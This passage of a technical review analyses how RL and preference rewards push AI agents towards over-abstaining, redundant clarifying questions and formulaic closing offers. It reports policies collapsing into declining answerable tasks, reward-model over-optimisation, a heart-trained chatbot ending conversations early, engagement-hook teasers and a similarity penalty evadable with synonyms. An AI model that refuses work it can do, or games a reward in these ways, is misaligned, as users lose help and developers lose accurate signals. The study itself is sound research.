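The protection depends on the other rollouts attempting an answer. If only one of them does, the break-even point returns to 0.5, and if none does, abstaining always earns 1. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the simple reward for right answers, which scores errors and abstentions the same, so a group without a right answer gives no training signal. In the second stage, all questions use the *KARL* reward. Without the first stage's simple reward, Llama abstained on 50.0% of questions and answered 36.0% correctly, a lower share of correct answers than before training.

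The first stage may also work by removing Che and colleagues' first condition. Before training, Llama got 41% of its attempts right, so answering every question lost points overall when each wrong answer had a penalty of 1. After the first stage alone, it got 62% right.

Whether *KARL* is better than the fixed reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. With *KARL*, Qwen gave more than twice as many right answers, but nearly five times as many wrong ones. Based on the table, *KARL* is preferable for Qwen only if the harm is less than 0.75 times the good. For Llama, the limit is 1.5 times.

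*TIAR*, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues, also adjusts the reward to the question, using the abstention reward of 1 − 2p described earlier, where p is the share of attempts in the group that succeed. When this reward was put directly into GRPO, accuracy fell by 0.76 points compared with the fixed reward, and the combined precision and recall of abstentions rose by only 0.15. The cause is again the normalization. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the right answer's normalized score is 2.12 under the fixed reward. The new reward gives each abstention 0.67 instead of 0, which raises the group average and cuts the right answer's score to 1.54. Training therefore gives less credit to the one rollout that solved a hard question.

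Pan and colleagues therefore normalize the fixed rewards first and then add 1 − 2p only to the abstentions' scores. In the example, the right answer keeps its 2.12 and each abstention rises from 0.71 to 1.37. This beat the fixed reward on abstention in 17 of 31 test sets and on accuracy in 11 of 24, with average accuracy almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). Those counts are close to an even split, and each result comes from one training run of 20 steps on 656 questions. Using 30% of the adjustment did clearly worse than using none, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The adjustment also can't help a model that has already collapsed into always abstaining, since a group without attempts has no success rate to use.

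### From abstaining to asking

A question that ends the task and earns safe credit is effectively an abstention, like the stopping action in Davidov and colleagues' experiments, so the results above should apply to it directly. When the agent gets a reply to its question, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the results may not apply as directly.

The gate's arithmetic also applies here, because it holds for any choice between two actions. An agent that asks with probability σ(v) gains p1 − p0 + a − c by asking, and the same slope σ'(v) multiplies both this gain and the pull towards the original model. Suppose 70% of tasks are clear and 30% are ambiguous, and a question raises the chance of success on ambiguous tasks from 0.5 to 0.95. With an ask cost of 0.2, asking loses 0.2 on each clear task and gains 0.25 on each ambiguous one, for an average of −0.065. Training then pushes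 an agent that can't tell the two kinds of task apart towards never asking. With a cost of 0.05, the average is +0.085, and the same agent learns to ask on every task. A small change in the cost can therefore switch the policy between never asking and always asking.

The better real agents can tell the tasks apart, the less they resemble this one. Berant and colleagues' untrained model asked about clear and ambiguous queries at almost the same rate, so its gate was close to a shared one. Imitation training with varied penalties separated the two rates, which shows that the collapse to always or never asking isn't inevitable.

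GRPO's normalization also has an effect here. In groups of four, it could make a penalty of 0.1 act like one of 0.34. When only one rollout in a group of eight asks, the size of the penalty can have no effect at all. If all eight succeed and the one that asks is penalized 0.1, its normalized score is −2.65, the same as if it had asked and failed.

Always asking differs from always abstaining mainly in what the policy keeps learning. When every rollout abstains, all rewards are equal and learning stops. When every rollout asks, some succeed and others fail, so training keeps improving the questions and the use of the replies, but it no longer teaches the agent to work without replies. This raises p1 but not p0, so asking too often makes the questions look more valuable. A policy that never asks practises guessing and never learns to use an answer. These are predictions from the arithmetic,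 and no experiment described here has measured them.

The closest evidence comes from search agents, because a search, like a question, returns information and lets the work continue. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), standard GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in both 3B and 7B models, and in some versions the agent ended up searching just once on every task. Adding a regularization term prevented the collapse at a strength of 0.2, but at 0.01 it only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. An assistant with the same kind of habit would ask one question on every request.

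*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes training collapse as common among GRPO-style methods for search agents, and lists three competing explanations from earlier work: numerical instability, rollouts unlike anything the model saw before, and rewards that come too rarely over many turns. None of these is a closing gate, so the paper doesn't confirm the collapse law for asking. It does show that a policy with several turns can also go to an extreme.

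The repair only partly applies to asking. An agent could attempt every task and report its confidence, and the developer could set the confidence level below which it asks. But confidence estimates only p0, the chance of success without asking, which can be low because the task is hard. The agent would also have to estimate p1, the chance of success after asking, to tell whether a question would help. And since it never asks during this training, it gets no practice in choosing a question or using the reply.

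### When no rollout asks

Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes does. If an agent asks on 10% of rollouts, 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one question. At 1% the figure is 7.7%, and at 0.1% it is 0.8%. In a group without a question, training can favour one way of proceeding over another, but a bonus for asking has no effect, however large, because no rollout receives it.

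Gao and colleagues saw this happen with abstention. When they used the simple reward on all the questions in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining. The second stage gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions beyond the model's knowledge, but the model never abstained during training, so it never received that reward. It finished with 0.0% abstentions and 44.5% wrong answers. When the training questions were ones the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, even the full method ended with 0.5% abstentions. An agent that trains mostly on complete, easy requests could stop asking in the same way, before it meets an ambiguous one.

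The problem tends to grow during training because policies become more consistent. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. Coarse rewards, such as 1 or 0 for the whole task, make such groups more likely.

One remedy is to preserve the behaviour from the start, as the mixed first stage of *KARL* does. After that stage, Llama still abstained on 18.0% of questions. Another is to create the missing comparisons. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) does this with a method called Q&D, which returns to one step of a recorded run, samples eight alternative questions and continues each to the end. It also ranks asking above stopping wherever something on a list of the task's needs is still missing, so the policy can learn to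 ask at a point where it would have stopped. The method needs training tasks whose required evidence the developer already knows. Its questions go to a document search, so it doesn't account for the burden of questions on a person.

### Reward up, attempts down

When training collapses into abstention, the reward improves while the share of tasks attempted falls. In *KARL*, an untrained Qwen model earned an average of −0.22 per question under a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. After training on that reward, it earned 0.07, but the share of questions it attempted had fallen from 67.5% to 17%, and it got about half as many right. In a complete collapse, the average reward levels off at the reward for abstaining, here 0. A reward curve that flattens near that value may therefore be a sign of collapse, even if it rose throughout training.

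The signs can come very early. In Che and colleagues' 1.5B runs, the gate had closed by the tenth step, so a check every few hundred steps would have missed the change as it happened. They could also read the probability of a direct answer from the model itself, which shows a decline that a few sampled rollouts would miss.

When questions return a reply, the share of tasks attempted stays at 100%, so a developer can instead track the share of rollouts that ask. A developer can also track the share of groups that contain both rollouts that ask and rollouts that don't. This second share falls towards zero as the policy approaches either always asking or never asking, and it measures how much evidence training still has for comparing asking with not asking.

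A falling attempt rate can still be the right response to tasks the agent can't do. To check, the developer can set aside tasks that the agent solved reliably before training and make it attempt them at intervals, even if it would decline. If it still succeeds on tasks that it now declines, it has lost only the willingness to try. The developer can test asking in the same way, by removing a detail from some tasks and making the agent ask a question.

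## Questions about what the agent already has

In the cases so far, an agent that didn't ask had to guess or give up. But an agent can often also look up the answer in the conversation, a file or a database. Some rewards still favour asking, even though the user then does work the agent could have done and usually gets no better result.

### When asking is cheaper than looking

One training environment in *UserRL* (2025) tells the agent to get the information it needs by querying the user or using internal tools. Suppose an environment like this deducts 0.02 from the reward for each lookup step and 0.05 for each question. An agent needs a customer's delivery address, which is five steps away in a database. Looking it up loses 0.10 and asking loses 0.05. Both routes end with the right address, so the agent earns 0.05 more by asking. With these penalties, asking earns more whenever the answer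 is three or more steps away.

The gap widens if searches sometimes fail. If one search in ten returns the wrong address, searching earns 0.80 on average and asking earns 0.95. As with the ask cost earlier, GRPO's normalization can magnify even the smaller gap between asking and a successful search. If two rollouts in a group of four ask, two search and all four succeed, the normalized scores are +1 for asking and −1 for searching, the same as if both searches had failed.

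A developer could raise the penalty for a question to 0.12, so that the agent searches for the address. But the agent would then also stop asking for missing details that add less than 0.12 to its chance of success, such as the date format in the earlier example. Lowering the penalty for steps that only read avoids this. At 0.005 per step, the total penalty for the search is 0.025, and the penalty for a needed question stays the same. The agent may then read more than it has to, which uses computing time but not the user's time.

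A grader can also reward a redundant question because it never checks whether the agent needed to ask. *InfoPO*, for example, bases its information reward on how much the reply changes the agent's next action. If the agent asks a customer for an address without opening the database that contains it, the reply changes the agent's next action as much as it would if the database had no address, so the question earns the full reward.

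Sometimes the agent has read the answer but forgotten it. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) cites an experiment in which models scored 39% lower on average when they received the requirements over several exchanges than when they received them all at once. It describes details from the middle of a conversation as effectively forgotten. Asking does raise a forgetful agent's chance of success, and an outcome reward can't distinguish a forgotten detail from one the user never gave. A penalty for the question would probably teach the agent to guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) advises users to ask a confused model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. An agent could similarly reread or summarise its own conversation before it asks.

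### Four kinds of redundant question

| Kind | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier question | The agent asks again for the order number | Compare the question with earlier ones in the conversation |
| Asks for something the task states | The user wants prices in euros, and the agent asks which currency to use | Search the request for the answer |
| Asks for something a tool would return | The agent asks which file contains the login page | Run the search and see whether it finds the answer |
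| Restates the request as a question | The user asks whether a gesture is polite, and the agent asks whether the gesture is polite | Check whether answering the question would complete the task |

Better memory helps when an agent repeats a question, while making tools easier to read helps when the answer is in a tool. The reward in Trinh and colleagues' experiment deducts 0.1 for a repeat but has no penalty for searching.

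Agents may often ask about things the user has already told them. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, analysed 609 questions from all the models it tested. It found that 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 24% were about one the user had left out, and 23% were not about a requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably welcome, though. When a task involved taking an action that the user wanted to review first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm.

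### Needless questions on long tasks

*LHAW*, the source of the earlier busy-executive result, removes information from long tasks. A language model splits each request into pieces, such as a file name, a threshold or an output format, then rates how badly the task would suffer without each piece and whether an agent could recover it. The name of an output file scores 0 for recoverability because only the user knows it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5, and an obvious default scores 1. The method favours removing pieces that matter and that the agent can't recover.

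Agents then attempt each shortened task several times. The missing piece counts as critical if they always fail, and as "benign" if they always succeed, because they could fill it in themselves. Of the 285 tasks in the final set, 121 are critical, 70 are benign and 94 had mixed results.

Asking about the missing piece of a benign task is redundant or nearly so, and the pass rates are consistent with this. Access to a simulated user changed the pass rate on benign tasks by an average of −0.4 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On critical tasks from one of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate from 14% to 70%.

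A language model then judged every attempt that contained a question. It applied three flags for over-clarification:

- Redundant: the agent repeats a question or asks about information it has already received.
- Unnecessary: the agent asks about something that the task states.
- Excessive cost: the agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them.

The table gives the share of attempts with over-clarification, out of those that contained a question.

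| Model | Attempts with questions | Over-clarification, all | Over-clarification, failed attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 16% |

GPT-5.2 was the most likely to ask needlessly and the least likely to ask too little. It asked in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, compared with 50–73% for the other models. The instructions encouraged questions by telling every agent that the task might be missing critical information and that it should use the question tool.

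The rates are an incomplete measure of redundancy. *LHAW* breaks the flags down only for GPT-5.2, so for the other models the table doesn't separate repeated questions from questions about stated facts. The excessive-cost flag must rarely have applied, because models that asked averaged fewer than two questions per attempt. Questions that the agent could have answered by exploring have their own flag under a different heading, so these rates may not include them.

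### Similar information from fewer questions

An agent that explores first can learn as much from the user with fewer questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten 500 software issues to vague summaries. A simulated user answered the coding agent's questions from the full issue. To estimate how much each agent learned, the researchers converted the summary and everything the agent knew after its questions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured the distance between the two.

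Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02 questions per issue and gained 0.179 on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03 and gained 0.171, which is 96% of the information from a third fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude exploring the code first and asking about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately, including about details it could have found in the code. It is unclear whether Qwen's extra questions led to better code, because the paper gives two sets of success rates for these models and a different model did better in each.

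The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count this information as redundant, since an agent can recover it from the code. They compared how often each model fixed the issue when it had obtained the file locations from the user and when it hadn't:

| Model | Issues where it obtained locations | Fixed without them | Fixed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
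| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Qwen often received the locations from its user and then searched the code anyway, finding the same files again. DeepSeek, by contrast, succeeded nearly three times as often with the locations as without them, but it chose when to ask, so the two sets of issues may not be equally hard.

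If the locations did cause DeepSeek's gain of 8.6 points, the question was worth asking at k = 0.05, even though a stronger agent would never need it. What an agent can easily find for itself therefore depends on the agent, and a list of forbidden questions written for a strong model could hurt a weak one. But an agent that always gets file locations from its user during training has little reason to get better at finding them, so the question continues to seem useful.

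Real users may not know the answer either. Many people who report a bug don't know which file causes it. If the simulated user always knows, such questions will seem more useful in training than they are with real users.

### A penalty for repeating the request

*Clarify or Answer* includes a novelty term in its reward to discourage agents from repeating the user's question. The term depends on the Jaccard similarity between the clarifying question and the original, which is the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The agent loses 0.3 if the similarity is above 0.8, loses 0.1 if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, and gains 0.3 if it is below 0.6.

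In one of the paper's examples, a user shows a photo of a 12-hour clock and asks for the time on a 24-hour schedule. An untrained model asked what the current time was on a 24-hour clock, and the simulated user replied 10:20. The model's question and the user's share 8 of their 13 distinct words, a similarity of 0.62, so the model would lose 0.1 in reward. The trained model asked whether the clock was showing morning or afternoon. This question shares 4 of 17 distinct words with the user's, a similarity of 0.24, and earns a reward of 0.3.

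The term seems to have helped. In a test on a small model, InternVL3-2B, the score for questions whose answers changed the final result was 0.248 with the full reward and 0.107 without the novelty term. Removing any other single term that the test covered did less damage. The evidence is thin, however:

- The test removed the bonus for new wording along with the penalty for repetition, so it can't show which one mattered.
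- The score counts any change in the final answer, including a change for the worse.
- The paper doesn't report how often the model restated the request before and after training.

Whether the term was included mattered more than its strength. The model's questions scored 0.73 on a rescaled version of the measure when the bonus and the maximum penalty were both 1.0, 0.85 when both were 0.3, and 0.82 when both were 0.1, with margins of error of about 0.1.

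Word overlap is also easy to evade. "Which hour would a 24-hour display show?" repeats the clock question but shares only 2 of 17 words with the original, so it would earn the full bonus. A policy trained with this term could learn to substitute synonyms instead of asking better questions. A more reliable check would give the question's likely answer to a second model and test whether that answer settles anything the request left open.

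Developers can attempt the same thing with a prompt instead of a reward. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tells its question-answering agent not to rephrase the user's question and ask it back.

### Planting the answer

To find out whether an agent asks for what it already has, a developer can put the answer where the agent should find it and count the questions about it. This planted-answer test starts with a task that lacks one necessary detail and creates several versions:

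- The detail is absent, so the agent should ask.
- The request states the detail.
- The user mentions the detail early in a long conversation.
- A file or database holds the detail, a known number of steps away.
- The request has an extra sentence of the same length that doesn't help, so the agent should still ask.

The last version checks that the agent is responding to the answer itself and not just to a longer request. If the agent keeps asking only in the long conversation, it is probably losing track of what it has read. If it keeps asking only when the detail is in a file, the penalty for searching is a more likely cause. The developer can test this by changing how many steps it takes to reach the file. With penalties of 0.02 per step and 0.05 per question, questions should become common between two and three steps, and a larger question penalty should raise that threshold.

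Published experiments have run parts of this test. *Clarify or Answer* wrote the missing detail into each of its questions, turning "Is this behavior legal?" into a question about Germany, for example. It also made versions with irrelevant additions, such as a blue jacket. It then trained a controller, the component that decides whether to ask or answer, on labelled examples. The rates below follow from the precision and recall it reports on a test set that appears to contain 42 questions of each type:

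| Model | Asked when the detail was missing: before → after training | Asked when the detail was stated: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0% → 24% | 0% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43% → 50% | 48% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 83% | 19% → 43% |

Training more than doubled how often the largest model asked, both when it needed to ask and when the question already contained the answer. The 3B model asked half the time in both cases. The training used correct labels, not a reward for asking, so over-asking can arise without a faulty reward.

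*Ambig-SWE* made a similar comparison between complete and shortened software issues, varying how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never asked about complete issues, but it also failed to ask about 81% of the shortened ones. Moderate encouragement cut that failure rate to 9%, but the model then asked needless questions about 24% of the complete issues. Stronger encouragement raised the rate of needless questions to 36%, while the failure rate stayed about the same, at 10%. Raising an ask bonus might have a similar effect, with the first increase adding needed questions and the next adding mostly redundant ones.

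*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to placing answers far from the request. Its agents use phone apps for a fictional person with a history of 3,051 recorded events. When asked to "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an agent can find the restaurant in the history but must ask the simulated user for the time and party size. Human reviewers checked that each missing detail was either in the history or available only from the user.

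The seven models asked for only 11–44% of the details that only the user could provide. Of their requests, 23–40% were repeated, irrelevant, or about something already in the history. When Ning and colleagues added a clarification phase, the agents asked for more of the needed details and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

An agent can pass the test by not asking and still ignore the planted answer. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) put solutions into agents' working environments and found that agents sometimes discovered them without using them. A dedicated editing tool raised the agents' success rate but made them less likely to open a solution they had found. The test should therefore record whether the agent used the answer, asked for it or guessed. If the agent asks fewer questions about planted details during training but guesses more,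 it has learned to stop asking without learning to look for the answers.

None of these experiments followed an agent through reward training, so they show how to run the test more than what a particular reward does. To measure a reward's effect, a developer would need to test the same versions at regular checkpoints during training.

### When checking is right

A stored answer can be wrong. Suppose a customer's saved address may be out of date, and asking always corrects it. At k = 0.05, the agent should ask if the chance that the address is out of date exceeds 5%. If a mistake is ten times as bad, because the parcel is expensive and can't be recovered, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

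Penalties for redundant questions can discourage these checks. Under the 0.3 deduction discussed earlier for replies that only confirm, the agent gains by checking only when at least 23% of saved addresses are stale. If 10% are stale, each check is still worth 0.05, but the agent would learn to skip it and send some parcels to old addresses.

Conflicting information needs more judgment, because the agent can resolve some conflicts without asking. In *iPrefBench*, if a person who usually takes cheap rides requests a premium one, the agent should follow the request. If someone chose window seats for years but has chosen the aisle in recent months, the agent should book the aisle. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) focuses on the remaining cases and holds that when nothing shows which of two statements has authority, the agent must ask before it chooses.

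Researchers built versions of 63 office tasks with missing, conflicting or distracting information. For the easier tasks, they worked out, where possible, the smallest number of facts an agent would have to request. On these tasks, nine models requested almost nothing when the instructions were complete and about 1.4 facts when they were flawed. On average, every model's failed attempts contained fewer requests than the task needed. On the flawed versions, 22.7% of successes relied on information the agent had never properly established. These models seldom asked without cause, so a developer who penalises redundant questions before measuring them may be trying to fix a problem the agent doesn't have.

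Asking again can also repair a mistake. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) marks voice agents down for repetition and lost context, but it also points out that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless. If the system can't find a booking, the agent may have misheard the code and should ask for it again. In a transcript that showed only the two similar questions, this would look like a failure of memory.

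Asking the user to confirm something can also introduce an error. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' replies contradicted the task, and those runs scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. An agent that looked at the site first could have asked whether 2024 would do.

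The planted-answer test therefore needs a version in which the detail appears twice with different values and nothing indicates which is current. An agent that asks in this version, but not when the answer is clear, has learned to distinguish conflicting information from a usable answer. When a mistake would be easy to reverse, the agent can state its assumption instead of asking, for example by saying that it will use the saved address unless the customer says otherwise.

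## Closing offers in chat assistants

Chat assistants often end a complete answer with an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" or "If you want, I can write a shorter version." A user who ignores the offer loses only the time it takes to read it. Unlike a request for approval before acting, the offer doesn't hold up any work. Because these offers burden users less than most questions do, training can easily add one to every reply.

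Some offers are worth making. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 to the user, reading an offer has a burden of 0.01, and accepting it is worth 0.2 to a user who wouldn't have thought to ask. The offer then has a net benefit if more than 5% of users accept it. An offer to make a complaint letter firmer may well meet that threshold, but an offer to "explore this further" after a currency conversion probably won't. The burden also adds up, since fifty useless offers in a day cancel out half the value of one completed task.

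### From follow-up questions to teasers

Chat assistants made closing offers before users began complaining about them. In 2025, Meta's baseline assistant answered a greeting by asking how the user was, then whether it could help with something or the user would like to chat. ChatGPT's closing offers became a public issue in March 2026. In its launch post of 3 March, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised smoother everyday conversations with fewer "unnecessary dead ends". Later that month OpenAI updated the model again and, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update…*, promised in its release notes to cut back on closing phrases like "you'll never believe", "if you want" and "I can tell you three things that…". Users on Reddit and other forums had called the prompts annoying and designed for engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

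The last of those phrases, "I can tell you three things that…", does more harm than an offer of extra work such as "I can write a shorter version". The assistant could have included the three things in the same reply, but the user has to send another message to get them.

OpenAI has described its other recent changes to ChatGPT's style in terms of tone and length. On 10 February, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that made replies "more measured and grounded". It promised better pacing and fewer overly long replies from GPT-5.5 Instant in the 28 May entry of its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which doesn't mention closing offers. Without rates of closing offers from before and after the March update, it is hard to judge whether that update had a lasting effect.

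### How single comparisons reward an offer

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies have scores r1 and r2, the chance that a rater prefers the first is σ(r1 − r2), where σ is the S-shaped function used in the gate described earlier. Training sets the scores so that these chances match the raters' choices.

Suppose raters compare two replies that are identical except that one ends with an offer, and they choose the one with the offer 55% of the time. The offer looks attentive, and the raters don't have to read another one at the end of each of the next fifty replies. The reward model then scores the reply with the offer about 0.2 higher, since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. Nothing in the reward penalizes the offer, so the policy gains about 0.2 by adding one to any reply.

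The penalty for drifting from the original model does little to stop a slight preference for offers in single comparisons from producing an offer at the end of nearly every reply. If the penalty has coefficient β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the original model's odds of making an offer by e^(0.2/β). If the original model made an offer in 30% of its replies and β is 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, which raises the rate to 96%.

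Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that the same ratings suppress clarifying questions. A closing offer is not subject to that bias because it comes after a complete answer. Preference training could therefore produce an assistant that guesses what the user meant and then asks whether they want anything else.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that ratings gathered within a single session favour whatever makes the next turn pleasant. They focus mainly on flattery and emotional reliance, and argue from incentives and reported incidents. They do not measure closing offers.

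### Training on hearts

Preferences can also teach an assistant to stop asking. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew their preferences from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who add a heart to about 0.1% of replies. They chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

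They trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model three times, each with a different weight on hearts and the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

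| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Closing follow-up questions | baseline | about half | about half |

The follow-up questions in the last row come at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?" They halved because people tend to give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model gave high scores to replies that ended the conversation, and a question keeps it going. When one user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended its sympathetic reply with "What's on your mind?" A version trained on hearts wrote nearly the same reply but replaced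 that question with a list of resources. Another user said hello and was told it had been nice chatting. With the highest weight, the model said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish.

Reply length changed by 2% or less, so the model wasn't simply writing less. The farewells explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising its share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. The model seems to have picked up the farewell because it was correlated with hearts, and a model trained by raters could pick up closing offers in the same way.

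Hearts and farewells both kept rising as the weight went from 0.1 to 0.3, but questions had already halved at 0.1. The helpfulness reward may have barely distinguished replies with a closing question from those without, so a small weight was enough to reduce the questions. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation or sort the lost questions into useful and idle ones, and users may have been glad to see many of them go.

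The effect of a preference signal on closing offers therefore depends on when people give it. If people give hearts as they leave, rewarding hearts favors responses that end the conversation. Rewarding a model when the user sends another message would favor anything that prompts one, including teasers. Han and colleagues chose a signal associated with people coming back, but the model trained on it learned to end conversations early. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two scores together.

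### Stacked questions in counselling

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. In one conversation, a patient says that praying is all they can do when stressed. After 200 training steps on the reward model alone, the trained model ended its reply by asking whether the patient wanted to talk about anything else or keep going with this, a question that would fit almost any conversation.

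The Dynalize method adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent rollouts, with labels showing which ones training is reinforcing. If it finds a bad habit in the reinforced replies, it writes a short description of the habit, and another model checks every later reply against that description. Each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes a penalty once sampled replies no longer trigger it.

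In counselling, the method produced 20 penalties, six of them about how the policy asked:

- several questions in one reply (added at step 37)
- a menu of two or more options for the patient to choose from (step 97)
- a question wrapped in hypotheticals
- a long restatement of the patient's words before the question
- conversational filler before the question
- hedging around the question

With the penalties in place, the reply to the patient who prayed asked what they were praying for about their grandfather, who was ill.

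The results look like over-optimisation of the reward model. The policy trained without penalties finished with a higher reward-model score than the penalised policy (1.00 against 0.92) but did worse on a separate benchmark of simulated counselling conversations (3.39 out of 6 against 3.84). The gap was widest on the scale for natural, unformulaic communication (2.52 against 3.66). Over 90% of the unpenalised policy's replies had at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply had more than four.

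The instructions to the model that wrote the penalties already named stacked questions and formulaic closers as typical patterns, so the list of habits isn't an independent discovery. A word count is better evidence that the reward spreads habits. During training on the reward model alone, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Dynalize showed the same rise until a penalty for that opening took effect.

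The size of the penalty determines which offers it discourages. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a deduction of 0.5 cancels the reward for any feature that raters prefer up to 62% of the time. An offer that raters prefer 55% of the time would go from gaining 0.2 to losing 0.3. One they prefer 70% of the time, because it suits the request, would still gain 0.35 instead of 0.85. In principle, a flat penalty can therefore remove idle offers and leave good ones, provided the reward model can tell them apart.

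### Engagement hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for closing offers as part of a wider category, engagement hooks. It defines a hook as any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Cliffhangers, open loops and reminders that the assistant is always available count as hooks. A teaser would also count, and a plain offer of further help might, depending on how the judge interprets "beyond".

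The benchmark has 969 opening messages, based on real conversations with ChatGPT, and covers nine behaviours that a reply should avoid, including hooks. A message is checked for a behaviour only if an earlier model's reply to it had shown that behaviour. This produces 3,147 checks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge. Across 26 models, the share of failed checks ranged from 67.3% for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference.

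These totals cover all nine behaviours, so they don't show how common hooks are in any one model. On average, models most often failed to disclose that they were AI (63%), put themselves in place of human relationships (63%) and flattered the user (54%). Hooks were less common. The rates are higher than in ordinary use because the benchmark keeps only messages that had drawn a bad reply from some model.

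The test has two further gaps for closing offers. Huang and colleagues deliberately selected casual conversation, while many closing offers follow practical requests such as drafting and calculation. In the main test, the judge also sees only one reply at a time, so it can't tell a thoughtful offer from one the model adds to every reply. The longer conversations they withhold from publication come closer to testing this, but a check there fails if any single reply breaks the rule, so it doesn't measure repetition either.

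### Other explanations for the habit

A developer might have introduced closing offers without using a reward model. The people who write training examples may end their answers with an offer, and the model copies them. The developer may also request offers in the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before each conversation. Or the company may want longer conversations. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less use would serve the user better.

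These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Preference reward | Offers become more common during reinforcement learning, with the examples and prompt unchanged |
| Written examples | Offers are already common before reinforcement learning starts |
| System prompt | Offers become rarer when the same model runs without the prompt |
| Engagement aims | Offers that draw another message persist even where they make the reply worse |

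The first prediction has the best evidence. Han and colleagues changed only the weight on one reward, and follow-up questions halved, so a reward can change the habit even when the prompt and examples stay the same. Baldo and colleagues kept the task and prompts fixed, and the average number of formulaic habits per reply almost tripled during training. But about a third of the final number was there at the start, when the model had already been through general training and supervised training on counselling examples, so some of the habit may come from those earlier stages.

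Engagement isn't a fully separate explanation, because a company that wants longer conversations can get them through its choice of reward, examples or prompt. Han and colleagues' result shows that the effect can still differ from the aim. Teasers, which promise information instead of giving it, may be the best evidence that engagement is a cause. Careful raters comparing two finished replies should prefer one that lists three things to one that only promises them, whereas a signal based on the user's next message would favour the promise. However, a reward model could also have generalised from offers to teasers, since both end a reply with "I can…".

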